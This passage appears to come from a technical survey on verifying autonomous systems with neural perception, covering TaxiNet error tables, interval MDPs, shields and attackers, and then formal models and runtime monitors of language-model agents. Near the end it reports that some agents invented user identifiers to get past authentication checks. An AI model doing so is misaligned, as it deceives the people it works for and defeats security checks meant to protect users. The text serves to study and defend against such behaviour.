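The probabilities also depend on how the modeller divides up the taxiway. For their study of monitors, Păsăreanu and colleagues used the same number of pictures and the same heading rates, but only three position bands. Their code contains all the rates needed to repeat the two-move calculation:

| | Three bands | Five bands |
|---|---|---|
| Width of a band | about 5.3 metres | 3.2 metres |
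| Heading beyond 35 degrees within two moves | 0.0125 | 0.0098 |
| Off the taxiway within two moves | 0.064 | 0 |

The network is the same in both models, but a failure that is impossible within two moves in one has a probability of over 6% in the other. Each move shifts the aircraft by one whole band, so when the bands are wider, each move covers more distance and the edge is fewer moves away. To compare the figures properly, we would need to know how much time each move represents.

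At a heading of 23 degrees, the aircraft has to roll about 8 metres to move sideways across even a 3.2-metre band. At 5 metres per second this takes 1.6 seconds, in which a camera like the one in Akinwande and colleagues' test takes 32 pictures. In the model, a single reading determines the whole move. If errors were independent from picture to picture, a controller could average them out over the 32 pictures, and the model would greatly overstate the risk, but averaging would help little if errors persisted.

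Error rates may also vary within a band. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that a single rate for each band, even with a confidence interval, describes only the average over the band. They tested this on a simulated car that has to brake before an obstacle, using an artificial detector whose true detection rates they knew. It detects the obstacle with probability 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres, so an average over that stretch is too low for 30 metres and too high for 40.

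Calculating the car's safety from confidence intervals for each band alone gave a range that contained the true value only if the bands were very narrow. But fewer test pictures fall into each narrower band, which widens its confidence interval.

### What the test pictures must represent

Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the pictures the aircraft encounters follow a distribution that doesn't change over time, and that the test pictures are independent samples from it. They call relaxing these assumptions challenging but important.

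The test set doesn't have to contain the right mix of headings, because each row of the table is divided by its own total. The 63% share of straight headings therefore has no effect on the probabilities. But the probabilities do depend on the mix of conditions within each row, such as light, weather and the state of the surface. The rate of 0.304 for straight headings read as left is an average over the bright and dark pictures that happened to be in the set, and it may be far too high for an airport that operates only in daylight.

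The analysis without probabilities depends less on this mix. It needs the test set to contain each possible error at least once, but not necessarily in the right proportion. Even that is demanding. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 pictures, so both versions of the model treat this error as impossible.

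## What if the measured probabilities are uncertain or out of date?

TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 pictures, but it could still make that error. The other measured rates may also be slightly wrong, or badly wrong if conditions at the airport differ from those in the pictures. Engineers usually deal with a shortage of pictures by replacing each probability with a range, which brings non-determinism back into the model.

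### From counts to ranges

TaxiNet read 91 of the 2,101 left headings as straight, a rate of 0.043. A true rate of 0.04 or 0.05 could easily have produced the same count. The Clopper–Pearson interval excludes a rate only if that rate would very rarely produce a count as high, or as low, as the one observed. At a confidence level of 95%, the interval for 91 out of 2,101 runs from 0.035 to 0.053. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prefer this interval to narrower alternatives because it contains the true rate with at least the stated probability, however few pictures there are.

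The method also gives an upper bound for an error that has never occurred. If TaxiNet reads a left heading as right with probability p, the probability of seeing no such error in 2,101 independent pictures is (1 − p)²¹⁰¹. This is 5% when p is 0.0014, so with 95% confidence the true rate is at most 0.0014. (An interval that allows for error on both sides gives 0.0018.)

The error is dangerous despite its low rate. If an aircraft on the centre line points left and TaxiNet's reading is "centre, right", the controller turns the aircraft further left and its heading exceeds 35 degrees. At a rate of 0.0014, an aircraft that points left at 100 readings has a 13% chance of at least one such error.

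All the model's ranges must be right at the same time. TaxiNet's two tables have 34 entries, and if each range has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, one or two will probably be wrong. To make all 34 hold with probability 95%, engineers can allow each a failure probability of 0.05/34, or about 0.0015. The range for 91 out of 2,101 then widens to roughly 0.03–0.06, and the upper bound for the unseen error rises to 0.0034. Scarbro and Mangal point out that this is stricter than necessary, because the entries in a row come from the same pictures and their errors are related.

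### An opponent who picks the probabilities

An interval MDP has a lower and an upper bound for the probability of each successor. For each action, the lower bounds must add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, since otherwise no distribution would fit between them. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as an uncountable family of MDPs.

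Robust MDPs are more general and can attach any set of distributions to a state and an action. If all the sets are convex, as credal sets usually are, the model is a convex MDP. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) describes a robust MDP as a game in which a strategy picks the actions and an adversary, often called "nature", picks the distributions. If every probability range runs from 0 to 1, nature can give any successor probability 1, as in an ordinary non-deterministic model. The model is an ordinary MDP if every range is a single number, because nature then has no choice to make.

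A verifier can find nature's worst choice just by sorting the successors. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line but points right, and TaxiNet reads the position correctly. If it reads the heading as "right", the controller straightens the aircraft. If it reads "straight", the aircraft drifts into the right band, and if it reads "left", the controller turns the aircraft too far and it fails. The ranges below come from TaxiNet's counts for right headings. The probabilities of staying safe afterwards are invented, but in practice they would come from the previous round of value iteration.

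| TaxiNet reads | Probability of staying safe afterwards | Range | Nature's worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.98 | 0.49–0.54 | 0.49 |
| straight | 0.90 | 0.36–0.40 | 0.39 |
| left | 0 | 0.09–0.12 | 0.12 |

The verifier finds the last column as follows:

1. Give every successor its lower bound. This uses up 0.94 and leaves 0.06.
2. Raise the worst successor, failure, to its upper bound of 0.12. This leaves 0.03.
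3. Give the remaining 0.03 to the next worst, which raises "straight" to 0.39.

The probability of staying safe is then 0.49 × 0.98 + 0.39 × 0.90 = 0.831. Starting with the best successor gives 0.862, and the measured rates give 0.845. Nature's choice is the worst distribution within the bounds, because any other distribution moves some probability from a worse successor to a better one.

Value iteration repeats this step for every state and action. The worst distribution always lies at a corner of the permitted set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of successors, as Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) note in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*. With 21 successors, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42, there are 3,879,876 corners. The shortcut lets the verifier sort 21 numbers instead of checking every corner.

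Allowing for uncertain probabilities adds little to the computational complexity of verification. In *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, Puggelli, Li and colleagues (2013) proved that a verifier can check PCTL formulas on interval MDPs in time polynomial in the size of the model. The best previous upper bound was co-NP, a class that includes problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Their result also covers many other convex sets of distributions, such as the set of all those that make the observed counts reasonably likely.

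Collecting enough data is often harder. DARSY, a tool by Badings and colleagues, builds an interval MDP from a simulator and a limit on how strongly a change in the current state can affect the next one. This limit lets it widen each range to cover every position within a cell, which a single measured rate per band doesn't do. Nazeri and colleagues reduce the number of ranges by estimating each coordinate of the next state separately. This raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points with the same data, and needed up to 23 times less memory. However, the random disturbances to the coordinates must be independent, which engineers couldn't assume about TaxiNet's errors because TaxiNet often misreads position and heading in the same picture.

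### Why the answer is cautious

In an interval MDP, nature may pick a new distribution every time the system visits a state. Suppose a sensor outputs A with an unknown but constant probability p between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise outputs B. An alarm sounds if two successive outputs differ, which has probability 2p(1 − p), between 0.18 and 0.5. But nature can pick the second distribution based on the first output and give the opposite output probability 0.9, so the verifier reports that the alarm may sound with probability 0.9.

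Nature also chooses separately for different states, even if their error rates have a common cause. Suppose a camera points slightly to one side and nobody knows which. If it points left, the network errs with probability 0.10 in left-hand bends and 0.02 in right-hand ones. If it points right, the rates are reversed. On a route with one bend of each kind, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98 = 11.8% either way. An interval MDP gives both bends the range 0.02–0.10, so nature picks 0.10 twice and the verifier reports 19%.

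Verifiers accept this because independent choices let them find the worst distribution for each state separately. Sometimes the extra caution is also intended. For example, Scarbro and Mangal let the error rates vary at every step so that their guarantee doesn't depend on the rates staying constant during a run.

An interval MDP can still miss repeated errors, just as the plain Markov chain does. After TaxiNet has read a right heading as left, the probability that it makes the same error on the next picture may be close to 1. The model caps this probability at 0.12 because its ranges cover only uncertainty about the average error rate.

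### When a range includes zero

The range for the unseen error's probability starts at 0, so nature can choose whether the error is possible. Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every transition either has a lower bound above 0 or is impossible, which rules out this choice.

Whether the range of possible probabilities includes 0 matters for properties without a deadline. Suppose the retrying sender's channel delivers each copy with a probability between 0.001 and 0.9. The message eventually arrives with probability 1, even if the delivery probability varies within that range from copy to copy, just as it does at any fixed loss rate below 1. If the range starts at 0 instead, the delivery probability could be 0 for every copy, and the message would never arrive.

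Bahmani and colleagues found that verification becomes much more like a game when the probability ranges include zero. To check a long-run property, a verifier usually translates it into an automaton that reads the run. Many of these automata are non-deterministic and have to guess what will happen later. Consider a model with two states, *a* and *b*. The system may stay in *a* or move to *b*, and it never leaves *b*. The property is that the system eventually stays in one state forever, which is true of every run. The automaton has to commit at some point to a guess about which state this will be.

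If the probability of leaving *a* lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the automaton can wait until the system reaches *b*, which happens with probability 1, and then announce *b*. If the range is 0 to 1, nature can keep the system in *a* forever, so an automaton that waits for *b* may never announce anything. If it announces *a* instead, nature can move the system to *b*. The verifier would report that the property fails, although it always holds.

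Bahmani and colleagues proved that the automata used for ordinary MDPs still give correct answers for stable models. Other interval MDPs need automata whose choices can succeed against an opponent when based only on what has happened so far. The usual calculation, which first finds the states where success is certain and then maximises the probability of reaching them, can also fail. In one of the paper's examples it gives 1/3, although the best strategy succeeds with probability 2/3.

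They tested their faster algorithms for stable models on models of a drone and a spacecraft with up to 14.9 million transitions. They also argue that models learned from data are naturally stable, since every observed transition has a positive probability, but this is true only if engineers leave out the transitions they haven't observed. Engineers can treat TaxiNet's unseen error as impossible and keep the model stable, or give the error a probability range starting at 0 and lose stability. For a question with a deadline, such as whether the aircraft stays safe for nine moves, including the error adds almost no computation, because the sorting method works just as well with a lower bound of 0.

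### Using the ranges while the system runs

A shield is a program that checks each action a controller proposes and blocks those that are too risky. A shield is fairly easy to build when the system's true state is always available. Scarbro and Mangal adapt such a shield to a system that has only a network's estimates of its state. They model this system as an interval partially observable MDP, in which the network's error rates are given as ranges.

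An ordinary system of this kind keeps one belief about its state and updates it after each estimate. With ranges, it needs a set of beliefs. Suppose the probability that an aircraft is left of the centre line is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network now reads "left". It does this with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 if the aircraft is on the left, and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is on the right. The lowest updated probability of being on the left combines the least favourable values:

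0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54.

In Scarbro and Mangal's worked example, the most favourable values give 0.87. If turning right is safe only on the left, a shield that requires a probability of at least 0.5 allows the turn, and one that requires 0.6 blocks it. With more states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated, so Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a simpler, larger set. This can block a safe action but doesn't allow one that fails the shield's test.

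They compared several shields in simulation, with 200 runs for each setting. A run fails if the system becomes unsafe and gets stuck if the shield blocks every action. The table shows each shield at the threshold with the fewest failures, for the taxiing aircraft and for a robot that has to avoid obstacles but can distinguish only three kinds of observation:

| Shield | Aircraft: failed | Aircraft: stuck | Robot: failed | Robot: stuck |
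|---|---|---|---|---|
| measured rates only | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

The ranges reduced failures in both tests, but they also cut the share of runs in which the robot reached the end safely from 32% to 14%. Chance could shift each figure by a few percentage points. In a cart-balancing test, where one observation nearly determines the state, all the shields that could be run did about equally well. In the largest test, with 344 states, the calculation with ranges was too slow to use.

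They also tried an earlier, purely non-deterministic shield, which ignores probabilities and tracks only which states are possible. For the aircraft, it blocked almost every run from the start, because TaxiNet's possible errors allow so many states that no action is safe in all of them.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the observed results. If the shield requires a probability of 0.95 at each of 20 steps, the aircraft stays safe throughout with probability at least 0.95²⁰, or 36%, provided the ranges contain the true rates. In simulation, 66% to 73% of runs at this threshold did not fail.

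### When the conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers measured the probabilities and those in which the system is used. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds. In the first, a new controller may take the aircraft to different positions, which does not make the table wrong because it has a separate row for each true state. In the second, a change in the light can alter the probabilities in the rows.

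A new controller alone can invalidate some methods' guarantees. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to turn each state estimate into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Its shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. The guarantee assumes that future pictures are interchangeable with the test pictures, but the shield changes where the aircraft goes and therefore which pictures it takes.

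Confidence intervals don't account for changes in light. TaxiNet read 2,139 of 7,035 straight headings as left, which gives a 95% interval of 0.293 to 0.315. More pictures of the same kind would narrow this interval, but the rates on the centre line, about 0.04 in bright light and 0.55 in the dark, are both far outside it.

### Bright and dark

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* therefore uses a separate table for each condition. TaxiNet reads the heading correctly in 91% of bright pictures but only 54% of dark ones. The table below covers pictures taken on the centre line in which it also read the position as central:

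| True heading | Light | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | bright | 964 (93%) | 44 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| straight | dark | 499 (44%) | 621 (55%) | 14 (1%) |
| left | bright | 4 (2%) | 233 (98%) | 0 |
| left | dark | 1 (0.2%) | 473 (99.8%) | 0 |
| right | bright | 3 (1%) | 1 (0.4%) | 258 (98%) |
| right | dark | 188 (64%) | 23 (8%) | 84 (28%) |

In the dark, TaxiNet is strongly biased towards predicting "left". It recognises left headings slightly better than in bright light but misses most right headings. It classified a right heading as left 24 times, 23 of them in the dark. This error makes the controller turn the aircraft too far.

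A scenario is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, here 20 steps of bright or dark. For each scenario, the method calculates two things for every starting state: the probability of failing during the scenario and the probability of ending in each of the other states. Joining two scenarios then takes only matrix multiplication. If the aircraft starts on the centre line and points straight ahead with a probability of at least 0.9, its highest probability of failing within 40 steps is:

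| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| one pooled table throughout | 0.307 |

The pooled table overstates the risk tenfold in steady bright light and understates it by almost half in steady darkness. It also obscures the obvious remedy of not using the system in the dark.

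If the order of the conditions is unknown, it becomes a non-deterministic choice, while the errors within each condition keep their probabilities. The method then searches for a requirement on the starting distribution such that, whenever it holds, every scenario fails with probability at most ε and the distribution of the runs that don't fail meets the requirement again. If the initial distribution meets this requirement, any sequence of k scenarios fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

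For TaxiNet, the researchers proved this with ε = 0.306. The bound on the probability of failure is 52% for two scenarios and 84% for five, which gives passengers little assurance. The bound is more useful in their other test, in which a miniature racing car steers by laser measurements. On straight segments, the car never fails in the model, however many there are. With right turns added in any order, ε is 0.13, and with left turns as well it is 0.74. The designers can see from this that they need to improve left turns, and they only need data for three kinds of segment instead of every possible track.

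The method requires someone to list the conditions in advance. It has no table for dusk, fog or a wet taxiway, and the researchers leave gradual changes to future work.

### Does the model still fit?

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* takes a different approach and asks how likely it is that an existing model fits a new environment. The method has three steps:

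1. Collect the network's estimates in the original environment and build an interval MDP with Clopper–Pearson ranges.
2. Use a probabilistic model checker to calculate the lowest probability, over all choices by nature, that the system is safe. Call this 1 − β.
3. Collect estimates in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates lie within the ranges. Call this 1 − γ.

The last step is Bayesian. For each state, it starts by treating every distribution over the possible estimates as equally likely, as in Laplace's rule of succession. It then updates on the new data, draws many distributions from the posterior, and counts how many fall within the ranges.

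The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the new environment fits the model, and that if it does, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. Keeping the two numbers separate is useful because the remedy depends on which one is low. A low 1 − β means the system may be unsafe even in familiar conditions, while a low 1 − γ means the old analysis may not apply.

Wider ranges are more likely to contain the new error rates, but the guarantee must then cover worse rates too, so the guaranteed probability of safety falls. It also depends on the size of the cells. In one test, it was 0.036 with cells one unit wide and 0.695 with cells 0.75 units wide.

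In the main experiment, a simulated agent has to travel from one corner of a field to within two units of a target without hitting a barrier. It knows its own position but sees the target only through random noise. The researchers divided the field into 576 cells and collected 200 estimates in each. The verified probability of success ranged from 0.69 at the far corner to 0.84 close to the target.

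They then ran the agent in environments where the estimates were also biased in one direction. In four test sets without a bias, the agent always succeeded, and the method gave a confidence of 0.65 to 0.78 that the model fitted. In ten with a bias of 2.45 to 3 units, the agent succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs, and the confidence was always 0. The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy because the agent had to come within two units of the target and every bias was larger than that. The researchers left out smaller biases because they couldn't tell whether those environments fell outside the model, although an engineer would need the most help with these cases.

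The confidence figures also give less assurance than they appear to. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the whole model fits, but the reported figure is the median over the cells, so up to half the cells fit less well. The researchers chose the median because cells with few data points would otherwise lower the result. Suppose the agent visits 100 cells and the median is 0.78. At least 50 cells then have a confidence of 0.78 or less, and since the method treats each cell separately, the probability that all of them fit is at most 0.78⁵⁰, or about four in a million. A cell that narrowly misses its range needn't make the system unsafe, and the agent succeeded in every unbiased run. The median is probably best used as a warning that conditions have clearly changed.

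In the second experiment, a car has to gain enough momentum to climb a steep hill, and a network estimates its position from noisy camera images. The verified probability of reaching the top within 200 steps was 0.9991, but that figure is for starting points where the car was already near the top and moving at or near full speed. The researchers say the main limitation is the size of the models.

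### Attackers

All these methods assume that errors occur at some rate, even if nobody knows it exactly. An attacker who has found a picture that the network misreads, and can show it at will, can raise the error rate to 1. A range that allows for this has to run from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to non-determinism.

Tests with random disturbances reveal little about this danger. A very simple network might multiply each input by +1 or −1 and add up the results. One of TaxiNet's colour pictures contains 360 × 200 × 3 = 216,000 numbers. If random noise raises or lowers each number by 0.01, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically shifts by 0.01 × √216,000, or about 4.6. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the changes so that they all move the total in the same direction, shifting it by 2,160. Real networks are more complicated, but many small changes can add up in a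 similar way.

In some of their experiments, which they call adversarial, Scarbro and Mangal use an optimiser to look for the most harmful error rates within the ranges. The aircraft's failure rate with their range-based shield rose only from 25.5% to 27%. That is reassuring about measurement errors, but a real attacker doesn't have to stay within the ranges.

The right model for an attacker is the set of pictures they can produce, because a proof for the whole set holds whichever picture they pick. A robustness proof for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel doesn't cover an attacker who paints a second line on the taxiway.

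Engineers can still use probabilities for everything the attacker doesn't control. In an MDP, the scheduler can represent the attacker while TaxiNet's ordinary errors keep their measured rates, and a counter in the state can limit how many pictures the attacker may alter. Without an attack, the aircraft exceeds 35 degrees within two moves with probability about 0.01. An attacker who can alter both pictures can make this certain. An attacker who can alter only one does best to wait, because TaxiNet reads "centre, left" by itself at the first step with probability 0.256. When it does, the attacker only has to alter the second picture, so the probability of failure is at least 0.256.

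## How have language-model agents been modelled?

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate piece of code, the sampler, then draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text. Apart from rounding effects, the same text always gives the same distribution, so the randomness comes from the sampler.

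Engineers can flatten or sharpen the distribution with a setting called temperature, and at temperature 0 the sampler always takes the most likely token. The sampler's random numbers come from a formula that starts from a value called the seed, so a program that reuses the seed gets the same text.

A language-model agent is a program that sends a language model a description of a task, interprets the reply as an action such as "delete this file", runs the matching tool, and adds the result to the text for the next call. Many agents also keep notes in files or databases, so a document that the model read last week can affect what the agent does today.

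Researchers have modelled these systems in at least four ways:

| The language model becomes | A state records | The probabilities come from |
|---|---|---|
| a source of arbitrary outputs | the current stage of a workflow | nowhere, since there are none |
| a Markov chain over texts | the whole text so far | the network |
| a fixed policy in an MDP | the agent's surroundings | the rules of the surroundings |
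| part of a learned Markov chain | a few yes-or-no facts | recorded runs |

### Arbitrary outputs in a fixed workflow

*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) treats the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle" inside a finite-state machine. The machine describes the ordinary program that surrounds the model, runs tools, manages memory and asks people for approval. Wherever the language model decides what happens next, the machine has a transition for each possible decision, without assigning probabilities. Fang's test agent has about 120 states.

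Suppose an agent can read files, request approval and delete files. Its program starts a deletion only from the state *approved*, which it enters only when the user clicks a button. The language model may produce any text, including a false claim that the user has agreed. A verifier can still prove that the agent never deletes a file without approval, because no other state has a transition to *deleting*. The proof remains valid if engineers switch to another language model, or if an attacker controls every word of the output.

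Treating a language model as a source of arbitrary text works only for rules that the surrounding program enforces. Fang provides 23 rule templates in temporal logic. Some are easy to enforce in code, such as the rule that an agent may call only the tools on a list. Another forbids deceptive answers to people. No ordinary program can reliably recognise deception, and a source of arbitrary text can produce it, so a verifier would have to reject every agent that talks to people.

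Writing the right rule is also difficult. One of Fang's templates forbids an agent from sending an email at any time after it deletes something. In Fang's example, a user asks an agent to delete a temporary file and email a summary to a manager. Fang attributes the violation to the lack of human approval between the two actions. But the formula doesn't mention approval, so it would reject the run even if the user had approved every step.

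Fang's experiments test only weaker forms of the method. One form checks recorded runs against the rules, which shows whether those runs broke a rule but not whether other outputs could. It was 86.67% accurate on 15 invented scenarios, compared with 80% for simple checks of one action at a time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another form monitors an agent while it runs and could therefore prevent harm, but it was only 6.67% accurate. Fang attributes its failures on the harder scenarios to violations that took more steps than it could track, but it was only 13.33% accurate on the easier ones too.

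*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, rates the risk of bias in Fang's study as high. It also points out that a workflow can be checked before use only if it is finite and somebody has specified it in advance, while most agents in use plan as they go.

The survey also describes an experiment in which guard programs blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that handle customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. A model that allows the agent to produce any output can reveal this flaw before anyone uses the agent, because the possible outputs include a valid identifier that the user never supplied.

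### Every text as a state

The token probabilities can also serve as the model. If each state is the whole text so far, text generation is a Markov chain, because the network's only input is the current state. The chain is huge, however. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a prompt has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token continuations.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, make the chain small enough to check by keeping only the likeliest tokens:

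1. Start from a fixed text, such as "The player won because".
2. Get the distribution over next tokens. Keep the likeliest ones until their probabilities add up to at least α, but never more than k tokens.
3. Create a new state for each token kept, and send all the remaining probability to an extra state where the run ends.
4. Repeat this for each new text until it is L tokens longer than the original.
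5. Give every text a score, for example one that is positive if the new words are mostly male terms and negative if they are mostly female.

If the four most likely tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05 and α is 0.8, the chain keeps the first two and sends the remaining probability of 0.15 to the extra state. A model checker can then use PCTL, the probabilistic temporal logic introduced earlier, to calculate the probability of reaching a text with a given score.

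In the chain, Google's Gemma-7B had a 0.33 probability of continuing the opening words of *Lolita* with text close to the original, compared with 0.06 for the smaller Gemma-2B. Mistral-7B produced male terms after "The player won because" with probability 0.0365 and female terms with probability 0.0030. Gross and colleagues also describe Llama 2's continuations of "The exam was" as predominantly negative, but the probabilities they report are 0.01 for a clearly positive continuation and 0.003 for a clearly negative one.

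They call such results exact, which is true of the shortened chain but not of the language model. Keeping 80% of the probability at each of five steps guarantees only that 0.8⁵, or 33%, remains at the end. If the limit of k tokens applies first, even less may remain. The figure of 0.0365 is therefore a lower bound, and the true probability could be much higher, since nobody knows what the discarded continuations contain. The same applies to the figure for female terms, so the comparison suggests a bias towards male terms but doesn't prove it.

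The problem is worse in a test of readability, which kept continuations covering 60% of the probability at each of ten steps and so guaranteed coverage of only 0.6% overall. The probability that the text stayed readable throughout was 0.0158 for Gemma-2B and 0.0000 for Llama 2. Discarded continuations evidently count as failures, so these figures may mostly reflect how much the method discarded. Reporting a range would solve this, with the discarded probability counted as failure for the lower bound and as success for the upper bound.

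Shortening the list of candidate tokens may have little effect on the result for short texts. In a two-token test with α at 0.9, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 but changed the result only from 0.004 to 0.005. The analysis soon becomes impractical for longer texts. For five tokens from Mistral-7B, the chain had 255,085 states, and building and checking it took over 13 hours. Each result also applies to only one prompt. Replacing "player" with "athlete" or "contestant" noticeably changed the probability of male terms.

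### A fixed policy without memory

An agent's actions usually matter more than its exact words. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, therefore model the agent's surroundings as an MDP and let the language model choose the actions. In state s, the agent takes the action

π(s) = O(f(I(s))),

where I turns the state into a prompt, f is the language model, and O extracts an action from its reply. A fixed seed makes f an ordinary function, so each state has one action and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. The only probabilities left are those of the surroundings. The program builds this chain step by step, and asks the language model only about states that its earlier choices can lead to.

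In one task, the agent crosses a frozen lake, a grid of 4 × 4 squares with four holes. It moves in the intended direction with probability about 1/3 and otherwise slips sideways. Four of the five language models fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a small network trained on the task. The language models were small, with at most about 7 billion weights, so their failures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

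The fifth model, Mistral, had a probability of 0 of entering the water because it never got near the goal. Its chain has only four states, and any route to the goal passes through at least seven squares, including the start. A useful specification would also require the agent to reach the goal.

In another task, a taxi must not run out of fuel. The failure probability was 0 for two language models and 1 for the other three. Four of the five chains have 11 states and 11 transitions, so each state has one successor and each chain contains only one run. For those four, model checking gave the same information as running the agent once.

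The fixed seed can also make the result misleading. Suppose a language model chooses a dangerous action with probability 0.1 whenever its agent reaches a certain junction. With a fixed seed, it makes the same choice at the junction every time, so the verifier finds that the agent always takes the dangerous action or never does. If the agent runs with fresh random numbers and reaches the junction ten times, the probability of at least one dangerous choice is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Gross and colleagues say that access to the token probabilities could allow an exact check of such random policies, but the software they used to run the models didn't provide them.

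The policy also has no memory, since the prompt contains only the current state. This is enough for a taxi whose position and fuel level are the only relevant information, but most agents' prompts grow with every action. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) allows memory by verifying agents based on recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, in non-deterministic, partially observable environments.

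### A chain learned from recorded runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) learns a Markov chain from an agent's observed behaviour and uses the chain to predict trouble. It doesn't need access to the language model. Dantas and colleagues found no other study with a probabilistic model among the 38 they reviewed.

In the main example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for ten minutes or more while the stove is on. The method has four steps.

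For the abstraction, experts choose a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates. In this example, the predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Three predicates have eight combinations of values. Each combination is a candidate state, and the experts rule out impossible states and transitions.

The program records complete runs and counts the transitions to estimate their probabilities. In the recorded runs, 184 transitions leave the state where the robot is in the kitchen with the stove off, and 31 of them lead to the state where the stove is on. The estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or 16.85%.

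The program smooths its estimates by adding 1 to the count of every transition that the experts allow, which is Laplace's rule of succession again. If the state has four permitted successors, the estimate becomes 32/188, or 17.0%, and a permitted transition that never occurred gets 1/188, or 0.5%. If such a state had only three recorded transitions, a permitted transition that never occurred would get 1/7, or 14%, so the estimates for rarely visited states depend heavily on the rule.

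*The risk query.* While the robot works, a monitor looks up the current state and the probability that the robot stays safe from there on. If this is below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes. Suppose that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on finishes safely with probability 0.8 and leaves with probability 0.2, and that a robot that has left comes back in time with probability 0.6. (These numbers are invented.) If q is the probability of staying safe in the kitchen and r the probability once the robot has left, then

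q = 0.8 + 0.2 r and r = 0.6 q.

The solution is q = 0.91 and r = 0.55. With θ at 0.9, the monitor intervenes as soon as the robot leaves.

The query has no deadline, so the chain needs a state where the task has ended safely. Without one, a robot that could always reach the unsafe state would eventually reach it with probability 1, by the earlier argument about traps.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. It either stopped the agent or added a warning to the agent's prompt:

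| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| warning, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. It was better on both measures than stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.5. The strictest monitor was the safest, mainly because the agent rarely completed its tasks under it.

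They also tested the method on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. With the threshold θ at 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation, depending on the scenario. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required a θ of 0.7, but at that setting the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

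The method has a mathematical guarantee on how far the estimated probability can be from the true one, but the experiments don't meet its conditions. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the household chains need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs, but Wang and colleagues used 30 per task. They acknowledge this and present the results as evidence that the monitor is useful in practice.

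### Can a few predicates replace the history?

A Markov chain over predicates assumes that two histories ending in the same state have the same distribution over futures. This assumption fails even in the stove example. Suppose half of the robot's errands take two minutes and half take twelve, and the program records a state every minute. On average, two errands contribute ten transitions from the state "away for less than ten minutes" back to itself, one to the kitchen and one to a violation. The learned chain therefore gives an eventual violation a probability of 1/2 however long the robot has been in that state. The true probability is 1/2 when the robot leaves and 1 if it hasn't returned after two minutes.

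We can fix this model by adding a counter for the minutes. Wang and colleagues do something similar for traffic rules. When a light turns green, for example, a countdown of 100 steps begins, and the car must start moving before the countdown ends. The number of steps left is part of the state, so the chain needs no separate record of when the light changed.

This works when engineers know which part of the history matters, but any earlier sentence might affect what a language model does next. The three predicates can't distinguish a transcript in which the user reminds the robot that the stove is on from one that contains a joke about burnt soup. The chain over whole texts avoids this problem only because each state contains the full history, and that chain was already too large after a few words. Predicates can still give a good approximation if the rest of the transcript has little effect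 on the next transition.

Engineers can test for this by splitting the counts, for example by whether someone has just interrupted the robot. If the stove comes on after 17% of recorded steps overall, but after 5% of those that follow an interruption and 30% of the rest, then the model needs a predicate for interruptions. With 30 runs per task, many of the split counts would be too small to show a difference.

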